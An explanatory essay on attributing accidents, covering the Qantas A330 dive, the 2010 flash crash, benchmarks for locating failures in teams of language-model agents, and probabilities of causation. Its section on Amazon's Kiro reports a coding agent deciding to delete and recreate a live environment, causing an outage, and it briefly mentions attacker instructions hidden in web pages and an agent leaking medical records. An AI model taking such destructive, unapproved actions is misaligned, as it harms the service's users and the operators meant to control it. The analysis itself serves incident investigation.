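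Investigators had unusually good evidence that the accident required both faults. The same unit had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in 2006, apparently sending spikes for 30 minutes, and the crew reported no effect on the flight path. A330s and A340s had flown more than 28 million hours with the software without another such dive. Airbus's simulations also reproduced the movements on the flight recorder. Airbus had an interest in the result, but the 2006 flight independently supports the same conclusion.

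Unit 1 was malfunctioning, so only the computers worked as designed here. Both products still met their safety targets. The unit's fault had appeared three times in 128 million hours of operation, and the rate of dives was within the certification limit for an event of that severity.

The ATSB listed seven contributing factors, including the manufacturers' failure to foresee the spikes and the failure of 60 or more seated passengers to fasten their seat belts. It did not assign each factor a share of the accident, but it graded several by the risk they posed to future flights, rating the software weakness "significant" and the others "minor". This is much the same as Leveson's reply about priorities, and it avoids implying that unfastened seat belts and a software weakness each contributed a measurable share of the dive.

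After three years of work, the investigators still did not know what had set off the spikes. They traced them to the unit's processor, which was probably attaching the label for one measurement to the value of another, but could not identify the component responsible. They found that a software bug, vibration, temperature and radio interference were all unlikely triggers. The radio interference they considered included transmissions from a nearby naval station, which had attracted much public suspicion. They could neither confirm nor rule out that a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip, and it was not practicable to test the units at a suitable facility. The unit's memory had stored no fault messages, probably because of the same fault, so it was little help. The investigators also could not establish exactly why Airbus's design reviews had missed the weakness almost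 20 years earlier.

These gaps did not weaken the main finding, because the recorders showed both that the spikes reached the computers and how the aircraft responded. But they did limit the repairs, since the unit's manufacturer had not found the cause of the fault and could not remove it. The manufacturer instead improved the unit's ability to detect the fault, and Airbus removed the 1.2-second wait.

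### The flash crash of 2010

Extensive records of the 2010 flash crash did not lead to agreement about its cause. On the afternoon of 6 May, E-mini futures, which track the S&P 500 index of US shares, fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and then rose 6.4% in the next 23. Many shares briefly traded at absurd prices.

The official account, by staff of the two US market regulators, begins with a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the program finished in about 20 minutes, while a similar earlier sale had taken more than five hours. The regulators did not name the seller. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), it was widely reported to be Waddell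 & Reed, which said it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought some of these contracts and soon began reselling them to one another. According to the regulators' figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, this "hot potato" trading involved more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the volume at the time, but the traders bought only about 200 more than they sold.

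The selling program set its target as a share of trading volume, which was dangerous when traders were passing the same contracts around. If that trading raised volume from 20,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, the program's target would rise from 1,800 to 3,600 a minute, although no new buyers had arrived. Misunderstood Finance (2010), a blog, reprints the regulators' lesson that high volume does not reliably indicate how easily a market can absorb sales. Together, the programs could drive the price down even though each followed its own rule.

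*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) examines every E-mini trade over four days, using records that include the buyer's and seller's account numbers. It identifies 16 high-frequency accounts and concludes that these traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at a price before slower traders could. Its main evidence is that the high-frequency traders managed their holdings during the fall much as they had on the three previous days.

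That is evidence that a change in the traders' behavior did not trigger the crash, but it does not show that the crash would have happened without them. A program that behaves as usual can still be a but-for cause, as AWS's clean-up was. The researchers seem to use "cause" for whatever departed from normal, which was the huge sale. But other sellers clearly mattered too, since the selling program averaged about 2,700 contracts a minute during the fall, while the group of traders who were mainly selling that day often sold more than 5,000.

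The academic and official accounts are also less independent of each other than they look. The regulators based part of their account on an early version of the study, and some of the researchers had worked for one of the regulators. The data are confidential, and that regulator later cut off academic access. Kirilenko and colleagues admit that nobody is likely to verify their results independently.

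US authorities added a third possible cause in 2015, when they charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with using a program to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel. They alleged that this had contributed to the crash. Such orders can push a price down by making it look as if many people want to sell. In 2016, Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing deceptive orders, known as spoofing. His plea does not establish that the crash would not have happened without him. The academic study could not have tested this, because its data cover only completed trades, not canceled orders.

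Comparing the three candidates properly would require rerunning the afternoon without each one in turn, and thousands of other traders would then have acted differently. The closest thing to an experiment came at 2:45 p.m., when the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover, although the big seller had sold fewer than half of its contracts. This suggests that how fast the programs were reacting to one another mattered more than how much was left to sell.

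## How well can failures in teams of language-model agents be traced?

Teams of language-model agents are easier to study than the flash crash of 6 May 2010. They record much of what they do in ordinary language, and researchers can often restart them from a saved point, whereas nobody can rerun the crash without the large seller. Since 2025, researchers have collected failed runs and measured how often a program can identify the agent that went wrong and the step where it did. The best methods usually find the agent, but on the most widely used collection they miss the exact step more than half the time.

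### How a team works and what it records

An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and returns the results to it. In a team, each agent has a role. An orchestrator might split a task between an agent that searches the web and one that writes code, then ask another agent to check the results. Usually only one agent acts at a time, so a run can be recorded as a numbered list of steps. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that one invented fact or misdirected message can pass through many rounds and cause further errors that hide where the trouble began.

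A trace is the record of a run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a short one in which a team plans a first visit to Walt Disney World. A planner divides up the task, a search agent looks up the parks and then the tickets, the planner drafts a three-day plan, a verifier approves it, and the planner gives the final recommendation. For each step, the trace records the agent's name, its input and output, and the raw results of any tool it used. A header lists the agents, their instructions and tools, and the code that connects them.

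An agent's inputs can reveal errors that its outputs do not show. The user in this example asked about a first-time visitor, but the verifier's input asked whether the plan would suit a family. The verifier replied only that the plan was feasible and that one type of ticket was optional. Someone who had only the outputs would not know that the verifier had answered a slightly different question. The change did no harm here, but in a failed run it could fully explain the failure, and the fault would lie with whatever wrote the verifier's input.

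### Two rules for naming the culprit

Most researchers look for the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write this as a formula. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ̃ᵢ be the run that would have followed if the agent at step i had acted correctly. The decisive step is then:

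i* = min { i : Z(τ̃ᵢ) = 0 }

This is the but-for test applied to every step, with a rule for choosing among the steps that pass.

Chen and colleagues use a different rule for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They look for the step at which failure became inevitable, taking each agent's role into account. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake, the run counts as recoverable until that agent misses it.

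Suppose a user asks for the length of a tunnel in kilometers, and the team does this:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the searcher for the length in kilometers |
| 2 | Searcher | Finds a page that gives 35 miles, and reports 35 kilometers |
| 3 | Checker | Has instructions to compare figures with their source, but approves this one without opening the page |
| 4 | Writer | Answers "35 kilometers" |

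The right answer is about 56 kilometers. Under the decisive-error rule, the searcher is responsible, because the planner did nothing wrong and the team would have answered correctly if the searcher had converted the figure. The checker is responsible under TraceElephant's rule, because the mistake was still recoverable at step 2, since the checker was supposed to compare the figure with the page. If the team had no checker, the searcher would be responsible under both rules.

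Correcting either agent would have made the answer correct, so the rules differ only in which cause to report. TraceElephant's rule depends on each agent's assigned job, much like McGrath's view that an omission is a cause only if someone was supposed to act. The rule suits an engineer who expects search agents to make mistakes and wants to know why the safeguard failed. But a company could use it to shift blame away from a poor search agent by adding a checker that rarely works.

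The formal version of this rule is hard to take literally. Chen and colleagues define failure as inevitable when every possible continuation of the run fails. The writer at step 4 might, by chance, have decided to look up the tunnel again, so failure was not yet inevitable by that definition. Applied literally, the rule would attribute many failures to steps nearer the end of the run, so the people who labeled the runs presumably relied on what each agent was supposed to do.

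### From Who&When to TraceElephant

Who&When, published in 2025, was the first benchmark of this kind. It contains 184 failed runs by teams answering questions from two tests of general-purpose assistants. 58 of the runs come from Magentic-One, a team with hand-designed roles, and 126 come from CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a new team for each task. Experts read each run and marked the decisive step and the agent responsible.

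The benchmark's creators tried three ways of having a language model find the error: reading the whole trace at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first decisive error, or repeatedly choosing which half of the remaining trace contained the error. According to Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, identified the correct agent 51% to 54% of the time and the correct step about 13% of the time. The step accuracy is no better than chance, which is about 14% when Liao and colleagues' figures for random guessing are weighted by the number of runs in each group.

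Missing information may be part of the reason. Who&When's traces record the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the failures could not be reliably attributed by developers using such logs.

To build TraceElephant, released in April 2026, researchers recorded 380 runs, using a program placed between the agents and the language model to copy every request and reply. Of these runs, 220 failed: 91 from Magentic-One, 85 from CaptainAgent and 44 from SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single programming agent, but its planning and tool-use modules count as separate components.

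Three experienced developers labeled the failures. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised against drawing even tentative conclusions from data with agreement below about 0.67. The final labels are unanimous, but the developers often disagreed at first, especially about the step.

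The best method that used only the trace let GPT-4o browse it and open individual steps. It identified the right agent in 65.9% of failures and the right step in 30.3%. For these figures, GPT-4o was also told the correct answer to the task or whether the program passed its tests. Without this information, accuracy fell to 59.1% and 26.1%.

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the trace:

| What the model could see | Right agent | Right step |
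|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata (agents' instructions, tools and system design) | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

A model given only the agents' outputs can still often guess which agent was responsible for a failure, perhaps because some roles fail more than others, but it is much worse at finding the step. Chen and colleagues found that recording everything raised accuracy on the step from 17% to 30%. They describe this as a 76% improvement, which is correct in relative terms, but the model still chose the wrong step in more than two-thirds of failures.

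Early errors are the hardest to find. In Magentic-One's runs, step accuracy was 52% when the decisive step came in the last third of the run and 8% when it came in the first third. Its decisive errors were concentrated near the beginning, when the orchestrator planned the work. A bad plan may look reasonable until a search fails 20 steps later.

The researchers also let the model test its candidate answers by re-running the system. It proposed up to three steps where the mistake might have occurred, changed the input at each one to steer the agent away from that mistake, and examined the next three steps. This raised step accuracy to 33.3%, a gain of about six correct answers in 220 runs, and agent accuracy to 66.7%.

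### What graphs and training add

Reading a whole trace works poorly when the trace is long. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *DCFA* that step accuracy on Who&When averages around 15% for traces of about 10 steps and falls almost to zero near 100. Some traces are too long to fit into a model's input, so *SAFARI* gives the model tools to search the trace and a memory to store what it finds.

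Another approach is to graph how information moved between steps. Liao and colleagues' program, EMFA, starts from the wrong answer and works backward through every step that supplied information for it. It then works forward, marking where a mistake entered, which agents only passed it on, and whether anyone corrected it. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat an action without making progress. The two searches leave at most four candidates, and a language model judges which correction would have made the run succeed.

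Most of the method's accuracy comes from the graph. When Liao and colleagues removed the part that follows mistakes from step to step, accuracy on the hand-designed team fell from 32.76% to 1.72%. Removing the search for loops made little difference there, but reduced accuracy on the automatically assembled teams from 50% to 33%.

Researchers can also train a model to attribute failures. This requires many labeled examples, which they usually make by inserting errors into runs. *AgenTracer* supplies one such collection. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on an extended version of it. On new examples from the same collection, the model found the right agent 81% of the time and the right step 63% of the time. On Who&When, without further training, those figures were only 46% and 20%.

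Inserted errors may be too easy to recognize. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error. The labels are unusually certain because the researchers know where they put the error. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, given the reasoning from one step at a time, found the altered step in 95% to 100% of runs from the two agent systems that record reasoning. In one of these systems, the recorded reasoning usually stopped at the altered step, so picking the last step with reasoning would be right 99.7% of the time. A model trained on such data could score very well without learning anything about causes. This is a plausible reason for ASCon's drop, but nobody has shown that it is the cause, since the audit examined a different collection.

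ASCon was more useful when its predictions were given to another model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general language model, found the right step in 22% of Who&When runs by itself and in 43% when it also received ASCon's predictions.

The best results from August to October 2026 are remarkably close:

| Method | Right step, hand-designed team (58 runs) | Right step, assembled teams (126 runs) | Right step, all 184 runs |
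|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole trace at once | 5.2% | 15.9% | 12.5% |
| Jiang and colleagues: ASCon with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Not given | Not given | 43.5% |
| Wang and colleagues: DCFA with DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | 53.2% | 43.5% |
| Liao and colleagues: EMFA with GPT-4o | 32.8% | 50.0% | 44.6% |

EMFA leads by about two runs out of 184, and chance alone could produce a much larger gap. DCFA's formulas also use the correct answer to the task, an advantage EMFA did not have. None of these tests used the strongest models available in late 2026, so the figures may understate what is now possible. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) points out that labels for the first mistake are judgments, so a high score would show that a program agrees with the experts, but not necessarily that it has found the cause.

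### When a model only imagines the correction

EMFA and DCFA both use a language model to read the trace and estimate what a correction would have changed, without re-running anything. This can bias the result.

Wang and colleagues describe a run in which a team had to find a missing character in a program. The web agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and an assistant made up a solution from them at step 12. The team answered "k" instead of a backtick. DCFA classified step 12 as decisive because correcting step 8 or step 9 would have helped but would not have been enough.

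That conclusion may come from how DCFA tests steps. To judge a step, it corrects everything up to that step and leaves the later steps unchanged. So when it corrects steps 8 and 9, the assistant's invention at step 12 remains, and the answer is likely to stay wrong. In a real re-run, the assistant would have received complete definitions and might not have invented anything.

The calculation also credits each step only with what its correction adds to the earlier corrections. DCFA uses only this order, whereas the Shapley value averages over every order. If two errors both had to be corrected to prevent the failure, the later one would get all the credit, but if correcting either was enough, the earlier one would get it all.

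### What a real re-run can establish

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames something in an agent's history should either restore the run to that point, change only that thing and let the agent continue, or use a method that others have checked against such tests. The logic is the same as for replaying a car crash, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp show that restoring a run is harder than it looks.

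Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task, run without a language model, in which tools sometimes failed at random. They then compared restored copies of each state with the original run. The copies were identical to the saved states by the usual check, and all the copies of a state behaved alike, so an investigator who compared them only with one another would have missed the problem. They differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that too, every copy matched the original run.

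The task's final result was the same in every case, so these differences might not have changed an attribution. When a language model makes the decisions, a different tool failure could easily lead to a different plan, but the experiment did not test this.

Investigators also need to know how often the team would have succeeded without any repair. According to *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), a method called DoVer accepts a repair that succeeds in two of three replays. If a team would succeed in 40% of unaltered replays by luck, a useless repair would succeed in at least two of three about 35% of the time. Replaying the unaltered version just as often would expose this.

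*Repairs for Whom?* also notes that a repair that works for one model may not work for another. A replay may therefore provide little evidence about a failure if the developer has withdrawn the original model, as with car software that has since been updated.

A repair can succeed without identifying the original mistake. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis by whether the proposed intervention works, and acknowledges that the diagnosed cause may not be the earliest one. In the tunnel example, telling the writer to check the units could correct the answer, even though the error occurred two steps earlier.

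What investigators learn also depends on whether they change the message history or the environment the agents act in. Suppose an agent deletes a file and reports this to another agent, which then makes a mistake. Removing the report from the second agent's input shows the effect of the message, but the file is still missing. To test the effect of the deletion, investigators have to restore the file as well.

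Failures to act are difficult to attribute with any method. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) labels decisive steps by replaying changes to a database. If an agent failed because it never made a necessary change, there is no wrong action to correct, so the paper assigns the failure to the point where the agent gave up. This convention is reasonable, but the agent may have missed its best chance to make the change long before that point.

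### Is there a single culprit?

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that the search for one decisive step is misguided. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, released in March 2026, contains 289 runs. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done.

The three experts often disagreed. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and just one marked 56.1%. In and colleagues conclude that a failure can have several reasonable attributions. In their example, one analyst expects the team to search the web before writing code, while another accepts starting with code.

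These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because each expert could mark several steps instead of choosing a single decisive one. Suppose one expert marks steps 3, 5 and 6, another marks 3 and 6, and the third marks 3 and 9. Only a quarter of the marked steps have all three votes, and half have just one. This is close to the pattern in MP-Bench, yet all three experts would name step 3 as the earliest error. TraceElephant's agreement of 0.64 is more direct evidence, since its annotators did have to choose one step. It suggests that people do disagree about which step was decisive, but it cannot show how much of the disagreement is reasonable and how much is error.

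Re-running the task could settle some of the disagreements. It could show, though perhaps only after several attempts, whether the team would have succeeded by searching the web first. It could not show whether starting with code was a mistake, because that depends on what a competent team should do.

In and colleagues are right that several steps can pass the but-for test, as both the searcher and the checker do in the tunnel example. Choosing the earliest such step makes scoring easier, but the later ones are causes of the failure too.

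They also argue that language models seemed bad at attribution only because earlier benchmarks accepted a single answer. They had models analyze each run three times, ranked the steps by how often the models chose them, and compared this ranking with the experts'. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-designed team, while random rankings scored 0.13. On assembled teams, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for random rankings.

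The models clearly do better than chance, but this measure gives credit for partly correct lists, so it does not show that they can find the decisive step. TraceElephant's results suggest that missing inputs explain at least some of the earlier failures. In and colleagues also treat differences between repeated answers from the same model as different perspectives, but some may just be random mistakes. Their practical advice is still sound. Combining models from different companies raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82, and a ranked list of suspects is a sensible starting point for re-runs.

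### How accidents differ from failed tasks

All these benchmarks use cases in which a team failed to give the right answer to a task, but an accident can harm someone even when the answer is right. For example, an agent could answer a customer's question correctly but send her medical records to a stranger in the process. A benchmark that checks only the answer would count this run as a success.

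The benchmarks also treat only the agents and steps in the trace as possible causes. In an accident, the cause may be a password that gave an agent too much access, a manager's decision to remove a human check, or an attacker's instructions hidden in a web page. Chen and colleagues stopped their re-runs after three steps partly because many failures came from the design of the system, so correcting one step often did not make the task succeed.

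Suspecting the wrong agent wastes a developer's afternoon, but it may lead an accident investigator to clear a dangerous product or damage a person's career. Wang and colleagues say that DCFA is meant to help people diagnose failures, not to judge accountability automatically. That warning applies to rival methods too, because step accuracy is below 50% even on the benchmark.

### A framework for agent incidents

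Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework for events in which the use of an agent leads to harm. Like Leveson, they draw on systems safety, and they look for causes well beyond the agent's last action. They divide the possible causes into three classes:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data.
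- Contextual factors come from the situation in which it worked, such as malicious instructions in something it read.
- Cognitive factors are errors in how the agent handled the task, such as misunderstanding a request.

Investigators need three kinds of information to find out which factors mattered. Activity logs can contain the user's requests, the agent's written reasoning and the pages it visited. System documentation, and sometimes access to the system itself, can show how developers built the agent and which version was running. Information about tools can show what the agent could do and how those tools behaved. Much of this information is private, so public incident reports usually leave it out. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that developers and the companies that deploy agents keep this information and give it to investigators on request.

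As with CAST, investigators still have to test which factors made a difference. The cognitive class of factors needs particular care, because a language model's written reasoning does not always reflect what determined its output.

### The dispute over Kiro

A dispute at Amazon shows how this would work. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service in December 2025. Engineers had reportedly let Kiro make changes, and it had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

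Amazon rejected this account of the cause. It said the interruption affected only a cost-tracking tool in one region and resulted from user error rather than AI error. The engineer's permissions were too broad, and the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. Amazon later required peer review for access to live systems.

Both accounts can be true. The interruption would presumably not have happened if Kiro had repaired the environment instead of deleting it, or if the permissions had blocked the deletion. Each factor passes the but-for test, so the disagreement is about which cause to emphasize.

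In the framework's terms, the permissions were a contextual factor and the decision to delete may have involved a cognitive one. There may have been system factors too, for instance if Kiro's instructions encouraged it to rebuild things from scratch. Three kinds of evidence would help to separate them:

| Evidence | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Activity log | What the engineer asked for, whether Kiro knew the environment was live, and whether anyone approved the deletion |
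| System documentation | Which model and instructions Kiro was using, and when it had to ask for permission |
| Tool information | Which commands the permissions allowed, and whether the deletion command gave a warning |

The approval matters most for assigning responsibility. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorization by default. Under TraceElephant's rule, the fault would lie with the engineer if they saw a clear request to delete a live environment and agreed, because they had the last chance to prevent the deletion, and with Kiro if it never asked. Under the usual decisive-error rule, the fault would probably lie with Kiro in either case, if the engineer's original request was reasonable. Neither rule could reach Amazon's answer, because somebody set the permissions before the run began and that decision is not a step in the trace.

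Amazon's comparison with manual changes needs to be tested separately. A person with the same broad permissions could have deleted the environment, but might not have done so. Investigators could copy the environment and give the same request to Kiro many times and to a group of engineers with the same permissions. If Kiro often chose deletion and the engineers almost never did, its decision would be much more than a coincidence. If both often chose it, Amazon's explanation would look much stronger. The test would have to start from the log, which neither Amazon's reply nor the newspaper's report included.

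## What can be concluded from partial logs?

In disputes like the one over Kiro, investigators usually have only a partial log, which lacks some of the inputs, decisions, commands or times needed to reconstruct the event. A partial log is consistent with several possible sequences of events, and an attribution is secure only if it holds in all of them.

### How one missing entry can reverse the verdict

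Suppose a cleanup program tells a storage service to delete a customer database at 10:00, and a second program sends the same command at 10:01. At 10:05 an engineer finds that the database is gone. Both programs logged the commands they sent, but the storage service's log is missing, so nobody knows whether it executed the first command or rejected it.

| | The service executed the first command | The service rejected the first command |
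|---|---|---|
| Which program deleted the data? | The cleanup program | The second program |
| Would the data have survived without the first command? | No | No |
| Would they have survived without the second command? | No | Yes |
| Would they have survived without either? | Yes | Yes |

Under Halpern's modified definition, the cause is the cleanup program in one history and the second program in the other. An investigator cannot tell from the partial logs which program was the cause, but can report what is true in both histories. In both, the data would have been saved if both programs had been blocked, but not if only the cleanup program had been.

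To conclude more, the investigator needs evidence that rules out one of the possible histories. If the service normally deletes data within a second and a customer read the database successfully at 10:00:30, the service must have rejected the first command. More entries from the two programs' logs might not help, because those programs recorded only what they sent.

In the San Antonio investigation, the Ford's airbag module recorded that the emergency braking system had received no command to brake. NTSB investigators pointed out that a separate entry showed the system was switched on, which ruled out that the driver had disabled it. Other explanations remained possible because the BlueCruise entries were missing.

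Imprecise evidence can still support a firm conclusion. The data Ford received by radio did not show whether each distraction alert came after 5 or 8 seconds, so the NTSB concluded that the driver had looked away for at least 5 seconds. A witness who had swerved around the stopped Honda guessed that she saw the crash in her mirror between 5 and 15 seconds later. Even 5 seconds means the Ford was not close behind her, so her car did not keep the Honda hidden from the Ford's driver until the last moment.

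### The probability of necessity

When several histories remain, investigators may still know how often a fault leads to harm. They can use this to estimate the probability of necessity (PN), which is the probability that the harm would not have happened without the fault, given that both did happen. It expresses the but-for test as a probability. In the notation of causal models:

PN = P(Yₓ₌₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

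X is 1 if the fault was present, Y is 1 if harm followed, and Yₓ₌₀ is the value Y would have had without the fault.

Nobody can observe the same trip both with and without the fault, so frequencies do not give PN directly. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove that ordinary crash statistics, with no further assumptions, leave PN anywhere between 0 and 1. The statistics become informative if there is no confounding, which means that trips with the fault would otherwise have been as dangerous as trips without it. If harm follows in a proportion p of cases with the fault and q of cases without it, then:

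max(0, p − q) / p ≤ PN ≤ min(p, 1 − q) / p

Suppose harm follows in 10% of cases with the fault and 4% of cases without it. The lower bound is 0.06/0.10, or 0.6, and the upper bound is 0.10/0.10, or 1.

An example with 1,000 trips on which the fault was present shows why PN has a range. Harm followed on 100 of them, and without the fault it would have followed on about 40. If those 40 are all among the 100, the fault was necessary for the other 60, and PN is 0.6. But the 40 might all be among the 900 trips that ended safely, where the fault happened to prevent harm. In that case the fault was necessary in all 100 harmful cases, and PN is 1. Investigators who compared crash rates from repeated replays got a range for the same reason.

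A result of 0.6 to 1 would meet a standard of "more probable than not", but it would not settle whether the fault met the ATSB's 66% threshold. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often asked whether a risk factor at least doubles the rate of harm, since PN is then at least one half. But a factor that less than doubles the rate may still have been necessary. If the rate is 6% with the factor and 4% without it, PN could be from one third to 1.

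### What narrows the range

In the example, PN can exceed 0.6 only because a fault might sometimes prevent harm. If investigators can show that it never does, PN is exactly 0.6. It is reasonable to assume that a burst tire never prevents harm. The assumption is less safe for an emergency brake that switches itself off, because the brake might otherwise have stopped the car for a shadow and caused a rear-end collision.

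Knowing the conditions of the accident also helps. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derives narrower bounds by using measurements of other variables. For example, suppose half of all trips are at night, whether the emergency brake is on or off:

| | Harm with the brake off | Harm with the brake on | PN for the brake being off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 18% | 2% | 0.89 to 1 |
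| Day | 2% | 6% | 0 to 1 |
| All trips, without separating them | 10% | 4% | 0.6 to 1 |

An investigator who knows the crash happened at night can be fairly confident that the missing brake mattered. For a daytime crash, the overall figure of at least 0.6 would be badly misleading.

*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains that partial knowledge of the mechanism can help in the same way. The standard calculation includes every combination of hidden probabilities that fits the data. Each fact about how the variables are connected can exclude some of these combinations, much as the customer's successful read excluded one history of the deleted database.

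The assumption of no confounding is often the hardest to defend. If the fault appears mainly in heavy rain, the same trips might have ended in harm 8% of the time even without it. The lower bound would then be 0.2 instead of 0.6. Engineers can estimate the harm rate without the fault by experiment, for instance by simulating a representative set of trips with the fault removed.

Tian and Pearl show how much experiments can add, using an invented lawsuit over a drug. In an experiment, 16 of 1,000 patients who received the drug died, as did 14 of 1,000 who did not. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. Comparing only the death rates in the experiment gives a probability of necessity (PN) of 0.125, but combining the two sets of data gives 1. The experiment indicates that about 28 of the 2,000 patients who chose for themselves would have died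 if none had taken the drug. The non-users already account for all 28, so the two users who died would have survived without it.

The paper acknowledges that its figures are contrived, and the result is very fragile. With one more death in the experiment's untreated group, PN could be anything from 0 to 1. Investigators who use this method need large samples and should report the sampling error as well as the bounds.

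Like the but-for test, the probability of necessity (PN) misses causes in cases of preemption. If the storage service did execute the cleanup program's command, that program deleted the data, yet PN for its command is 0 because the data would have been deleted anyway. Tian and Pearl accept that PN is too crude for accidents with several stages, where the analysis must include the steps between cause and effect.

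### What the US crash-reporting order makes public

People outside the companies and agencies usually have neither the log nor reliable rates. For American roads, their main source is the reports that companies file under NHTSA's crash-reporting order. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, applies if the automation was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, even if the driver took over at the last moment. A car can also count as involved without touching anything if its braking or steering allegedly contributed to someone else's collision.

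| Result of the crash | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) | Partial automation (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days of learning of it | Report within five days of learning of it |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Report within five days of learning of it | No report |
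| Only property damage above $1,000, and some smaller damage | Report the following month | No report |

Earlier versions of NHTSA's crash-reporting order also required reports when a Level 2 car had to be towed. Consumer Reports criticized NHTSA for dropping this requirement. A Level 2 car can now hit a barrier and be wrecked without appearing in the data if no airbag deploys and nobody goes to hospital.

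Each month NHTSA publishes a file that gives the reporting company, the car's make and model, the month, the road conditions, what the car hit and a narrative. Companies can ask to keep only three fields confidential:

- the version of the automation
- whether the car was within its operational design domain, meaning the conditions for which the company designed the system
- the narrative

NHTSA refuses confidentiality for everything else because police reports and crash databases already make such information public. After a confidentiality request, NHTSA withholds the field until its chief counsel decides whether to keep it confidential. To protect privacy, the agency also removes the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number.

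The three fields are among the most useful for attribution. Without the narrative, for example, a reader may learn that a car hit a cyclist but not who moved first. Even a complete report is only a summary, because the published file contains no sensor readings or software commands.

### Crashes that manufacturers do not know about

A company has to report a crash only once it learns of it, and companies differ greatly in how they learn of crashes. According to the NTSB, Tesla filed 2,439 reports on Level 2 crashes between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total. The next highest manufacturer filed 99, and nine filed fewer than ten each. Level 2 automation is also common in other companies' cars. In a study of nine manufacturers other than Tesla, more than half of the 2023 models could steer and control their own speed.

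The NTSB thinks much of the difference comes from telematics, the data that cars send to their manufacturers by radio. Tesla listed telematics as the source for 83% of its reports. This probably explains much of the difference, but not all of it. The NTSB's figures imply that Tesla also filed roughly 420 reports based on complaints, claims and other sources, more than half of all such reports. Tesla drivers may use the automation more, or the cars may crash more often while it is on. These possibilities can't be distinguished from the data.

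Ford had no comparable system. It learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, when staff saw the driver's post about it on an online forum for Mach-E owners. It learned of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB. Ford's cars sent some driving data wirelessly, but not whether an airbag had deployed. The car in Philadelphia called the emergency services automatically, but the crash data it sent to Ford did not show whether BlueCruise was on.

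NHTSA can fine a company up to $27,874 a day for each crash it fails to report, but not for crashes the company doesn't know about. The order therefore gives manufacturers little reason to look for more crashes. The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturers of crashes automatically. That should uncover many missing crashes, though it does not guarantee that manufacturers will report them promptly. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026), NHTSA began investigating in 2025 why Tesla apparently had not been reporting crashes on time.

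These gaps make the database unreliable for estimating PN. An analyst comparing two versions of a driving program would need the crash rate for each, but companies may have missed some crashes, can withhold the version, and do not disclose the number of trips.

### The 2026 Tesla crash in Katy, Texas

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and crashed through the front wall of a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver had been using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's newer Level 2 system.

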